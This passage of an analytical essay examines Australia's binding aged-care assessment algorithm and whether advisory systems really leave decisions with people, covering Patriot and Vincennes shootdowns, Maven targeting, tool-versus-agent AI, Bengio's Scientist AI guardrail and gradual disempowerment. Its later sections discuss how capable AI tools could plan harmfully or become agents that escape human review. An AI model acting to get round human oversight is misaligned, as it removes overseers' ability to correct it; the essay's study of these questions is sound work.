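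The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the department took this decision in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had expected to keep their clinical discretion, and that Lynda Henderson, a consultant on the tool's design working group, called the result a betrayal of the group's intentions.

At the inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for. According to the department's papers, assessors use clinical judgement when they interview people, choose among 11 validated tests and record the answers. An assessor who records that someone cannot wash alone may change the level. But assessors' judgement can affect the level only through the questions on the form. Suppose a daughter who cooks for her father is about to move abroad. If no question covers future changes in family help, the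 assessor can understand the problem and still have to accept a level that ignores it. The system would then fail the tracking condition for meaningful human control, because a relevant fact could not change the outcome.

The ban also gives assessors a reason to distort their answers. An assessor who thinks level 3 is too low may describe the person as slightly frailer than they are. This helps that person but makes the data the department uses to revise the algorithm less accurate.

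### Rules or fitted weights?

The department insists that the tool is a rules-based algorithm and not AI or machine learning, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The national auditor, ANAO, also calls it "rules-based" in *Aged care single assessment system*. Both descriptions are incomplete. The algorithm has three successive layers, covering a person's functional abilities, how well their needs are already being met, and "compounding factors" that make a case more complex. In an internal email of October 2025, an official explained that the Aged Care Rules spell out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations.

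Regression equations normally have fitted weights, and the department says it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments. The IAT is therefore best described as a non-learning tool that combines hand-written rules with a fixed fitted model.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* describes experts using people's assessments to score how much support they would need. If the department fitted the equations to those scores, the algorithm reproduces expert opinion and has not learned which level of support keeps people safe at home.

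The same October email says that the algorithm "is not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. A year later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. Both can be right, because a regression is readable, but only by people who have access to it.

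### The case for forbidding overrides

The department's main reason is fairness. It wants people with similar characteristics and needs to receive the same funding, and it points out that the money is limited. If two assessors would place the same person at different levels, the person's funding depends partly on which assessor they get, and a generous assessor uses up money that someone else needs.

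Evidence from other fields supports this concern. Formulas have usually predicted at least as well as experts, and most judges in the study of bail overrides did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. If the algorithm chose the right level for 80% of people, overriding would help only if assessors were more than four times as likely to change a wrong level as a right one. With eight levels, they could also replace a wrong level with another wrong one. If they picked the right replacement 70% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 5.7.

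The 80% figure is invented, because nobody has published the real one. The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed data from a three-month trial in 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments, but its review covered only whether the data were fit for building a classification system. It did not cover whether such a system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and the firm gave its opinion on the understanding that the department could keep one. The firm also thought it prudent to run a new classification for a time before using it to determine funding. Fewer than 3% of participants in the trial completed the scales for incontinence or depression.

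The department never trialled the algorithm before launch, according to Senate hearing evidence reported by Aged Care Guide. The department cites the 2023 trial in its defence. Both accounts can be true, because that trial tested the questions and gathered data. However, the Ombudsman found that it involved an earlier version of the tool and earlier legislation.

Requests for review have risen sharply. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition politician David Batt, cites officials' evidence of 989 requests in the first five months (about 198 a month), compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 (about 14 a month). Part of the rise may reflect a new programme with new charges. Aged Care Guide lists 92 decisions that reviewers upheld and 132 that they varied or set aside, so reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. It also lists 215 requests that people withdrew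 and 102 that had no legal standing. The 59% figure is a warning sign, but it is not the error rate for all decisions, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result.

The department's argument also omits a drawback of consistency. Assessors' individual errors go in both directions and partly cancel out across the country, but if the algorithm undervalues the needs of people with early dementia, it does so for all of them. Open Forum suggests that the algorithm may systematically allocate less than experts would and underestimate cognitive and safety needs. The department could reduce inconsistency without banning overrides, for example by requiring written reasons and a second clinician's agreement for every change of level. The reasons would also show where the algorithm tends to fail.

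### The Ombudsman's report and the response

The Ombudsman published the results of the investigation on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department had not adequately explained how answers lead to results. It had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review and publication of the algorithms used. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

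The investigation supports a conclusion about accountability, which is that nobody at the assessment has the power to correct a clear mistake. It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so it cannot show that restoring the override would improve the average decision.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

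The Senate Community Affairs References Committee had been examining Support at Home since November 2025 and was due to report by 24 November 2026, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Our submission to the Support at Home Senate inquiry*. On 26 November, Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee wanted clinicians to be able to override the algorithms. The opposition has introduced a bill that would allow this.

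A later review is a weaker safeguard than letting the assessor change the level at the assessment, because the assessor already knows the case. To get a review, the older person has to recognise the mistake, ask for the review within 28 days of the notice and then wait. The people who most need help may be the least able to do this.

Under the present arrangement, assessors can also be blamed for results they do not control. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, accused the department of blaming assessors for wrong results. Assessors are responsible for recording answers accurately, but blaming them for a level they could not change would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Healthed considers the comparison with Robodebt imperfect because an assessor still meets each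 person. That difference is smaller than it looks, because the assessor cannot correct the result.

### The argument that advice cannot take over

The IAT lost its advisory status by law. Many people would draw the line there and argue that a system that only gives advice cannot displace human authority. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system produces information or a recommendation and cannot carry it out.
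2. Nothing happens until a person with the authority to decide has seen the output.
3. That person can judge the output and choose something else.
4. The person therefore makes the decision.

The first two premises describe a system's design, and an inspector can check them. The conclusion depends on the third, which is about people and their working conditions. That premise can fail when decisions come too fast or in too great a number, or when the system determines which options people see.

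### Speed: the Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that classifies aircraft and missiles by fixed rules about how they fly. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The rules for that class were very broad because they were designed for threats all over the world, and the jet's identification signal was not working. The crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

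The crew had the authority to hold fire, so the first two premises were true. But they had little evidence to weigh against the software's label, and if the label was right, waiting could get them killed. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit killed an American Navy pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how the software displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The unit was in automatic mode, so its missiles launched without anyone deciding to fire them.

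Few enemy missiles were in the air, which made false alarms especially dangerous. The Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition flights in its 2005 summary of the Patriot's performance. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. An operator who knew this would have had good reason to doubt an alarm, but one minute is too short to work it out. The rules were simple and fixed, and the army could inspect them, but this did not give the crew more time.

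### When the people are wrong: USS *Vincennes*

A case from 1988 counts against blaming the machine. While fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain believed it was a fighter and ordered the attack about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

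The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed the misreading mainly to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. The equipment also contributed, because the large display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and operators had to compare successive altitude figures under pressure. An operator had also linked the airliner to a military identification signal that probably came from another aircraft at the airport. Iran has never accepted that the attack was an honest mistake.

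People clearly made this decision, and it was a bad one. The case shows that leaving a decision with people does not guarantee a good outcome, and that a sound system can fail to help if its display hides the decisive fact.

### Volume: Maven in the Iran war

Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helps the American military find and select targets. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

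The cause is disputed. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed old intelligence, warnings that commanders ignored and too much reliance on AI. Palantir maintains there is no evidence of a fault in its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

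A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not prove that people approved targets without thinking, because a military staff can examine many targets at once. If each target needed 30 minutes of a reviewer's time, about 21 reviewers working around the clock could cover them all. To settle the question, investigators would need to know how many people reviewed targets, how long they spent, how often they rejected one, and whether they had newer information than the system. Even a careful review could have missed the error if the record of the school was out of date and every reviewer relied on it.

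### Control over the options

A system can also shape a decision by choosing what people see. Suppose an employer receives 500 applications and software shows the recruiter the 20 it ranks highest. The recruiter reads all 20 carefully and may choose any of them, so all the premises seem to hold. But the software has rejected the other 480, and nobody has looked at its reasons. If it wrongly excludes the best candidate, the recruiter has no recommendation to override.

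Rotterdam's fraud model had similar power over which benefit recipients the city investigated. An organisation can limit this power by sending people a random sample of the cases the software left out. If the recruiter also read 20 applications drawn at random from the other 480 and would have interviewed several of them, the employer would know the shortlist was poor.

Courts have also begun to consider how a system's output is used, even when the system is labelled advisory. In its SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision when lenders rely heavily on it.

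Advisory systems do not always end up making the decision. Judges in Dane County and child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often departed from their tools' output. They had time, information of their own and permission to disagree. The Patriot crew was allowed to disagree but lacked the time, while Australian assessors have the time and information but are not allowed to disagree.

### Tool AI and its critics

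Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the same argument about AI that may become far more capable than people. His 2012 essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, distinguished tools from agents. Both work out which action would best achieve some goal. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool only displays it, along with the reasons and the alternatives. Google Maps, his example of a tool, finds a good route but does not drive the car. If very capable AI could take this form, people could examine its plans before anyone acted on them, which would avoid many of the dangers of a machine pursuing the wrong goal.

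The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful tool could still be dangerous. To solve a hard problem, the software has to search through a vast number of possible plans, and the one that scores best may be harmful in a way its users did not foresee. The search might also come to involve the kind of planning that makes agents dangerous. On this view, displaying a plan is a safeguard only if people can understand it, which is the third premise. A driver can see that a route leads into a lake, but a committee probably could not spot a comparable flaw in a 4,000-page plan for an economy.

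The essayist Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that competition will favour agents over tools because agents act without waiting for approval and so earn more. Agents may also become better at reasoning, because they can choose which data to gather, which experiments to run and how to allocate computing time. An organisation that uses only tools would then fall behind on speed and quality.

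The strength of the argument about speed depends on the cost of errors. Suppose an agent takes 3,600 actions an hour, each worth $1, and one in 500 goes wrong. Suppose also that a person reviews each action a tool proposes, taking five minutes and catching every error, so the tool completes 12 actions an hour. If an error costs $100, the agent earns $2,880 an hour and the tool $12. The tool does better only if an error costs more than about $500. Errors in online advertising are cheap, so agents should do much better there. In surgery or sentencing, one error can outweigh thousands of routine successes, and legal liability can add to its cost.

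Developers now sell agents that write software and use computers with little supervision, as Gwern's argument predicts. But the argument explains less about public bodies. Australia's government made the IAT binding to control a budget and treat people alike, not because a competitor forced it to. The tool is also neither an agent nor especially capable.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has tried to make the non-agentic approach more precise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and has no goals in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories and give the uncertainty of its answers. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025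 to develop the idea.

People could use the Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. This is partly a response to Gwern. If companies are going to build agents anyway, a system without goals could at least check them.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) works out how cautious such a guardrail must be. Suppose three theories fit the data and the guardrail blocks any action with a risk above 8%.

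| Theory | Probability that it is true | Risk of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 10% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 6.2%, so a guardrail using the average would allow the action. But if theory B is true, the risk is 10%. A more cautious guardrail uses the highest risk under any reasonably plausible theory, for instance one at least a fifth as probable as the leading theory. It would include B, put the risk at 10% and block the action. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a rule of this type is very unlikely to underestimate the true risk.

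One assumption is that the true theory is among those the system considers. The guardrail in the example would also ignore C, although C might be true. Lowering the plausibility limit to include C would block many harmless actions. The experiments used a small simulated environment, where a computer can work with the theories directly. Working directly with theories about the effects of a real business decision or a new drug is far harder.

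The guardrail also shows that a system with limited abilities can still have authority. A Scientist AI would have no goals and take no actions, but its estimate would be binding if it automatically blocked an agent. People would still choose the 8% limit, much as they choose the alert level for a sepsis model, but they would not decide individual cases unless the organisation gave somebody the power to lift a block.

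### Losing influence one step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever seized power. It observes that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these institutions need them. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and writers need readers. This gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes and purchases.

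If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. Each replacement can be sensible by itself, because the software is cheaper or more accurate. But companies that depend less on workers can use their money to influence the law, and a government that gets its revenue from those companies depends less on its citizens. Restricting each system to a narrow task would not stop people from losing influence, because the loss comes from all the replacements combined.

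The IAT is a small example of how one such step can happen. Assessors once had discretion without needing a later official to grant it in each case. Once the Rules prescribed the result, an assessor's objection no longer affected the level. New assessors may also never learn to set a level themselves, so restoring the override in ten years could be harder than restoring it now.

But the reaction is evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' account, because people noticed the loss and had institutions through which to contest it. Within a year, the Ombudsman had investigated, members of parliament from several parties had demanded human oversight, and the government had promised a review. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight essential. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these institutions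 still consist of people and depend on voters, and that they expect this dependence on people to weaken. Their account is hard to test because early resistance could occur both in a society that corrects itself and in one that will later lose the ability to do so.

### What each side would need to show

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Binding results are fairer than results assessors can change | Classifications by the tool and by several independent assessors for the same people, compared with the care those people turn out to need |
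| Advice leaves the decision with people | People reject wrong outputs much more often than right ones, under normal time pressure and without being penalised for it |
| Tool AI can stay in use | Tools do nearly as well as agents, or rules against agents hold even where agents are more profitable |
| Competition favours agents | The advantage remains after counting errors, liability and the cost of supervision |
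| A Scientist AI can act as a guardrail | Its estimates stay accurate for new kinds of harm, and it develops no goals of its own as it becomes more capable |
| People lose influence gradually | Institutions respond less to people's wishes where AI has replaced them, and people fail to reverse the change when they try |

Some of this evidence would be cheap to collect. The independent review in Australia could ask two assessors to classify the same few hundred people without seeing the algorithm's result. If the assessors often disagreed with each other, that would justify the department's concern about consistency. If they agreed with each other but not with the algorithm, the ban on overrides would be stopping assessors from correcting an error. The review could then follow the same people for a year, recording who went into hospital or ran out of help, to show whether the assessors or the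 algorithm had judged their needs better.
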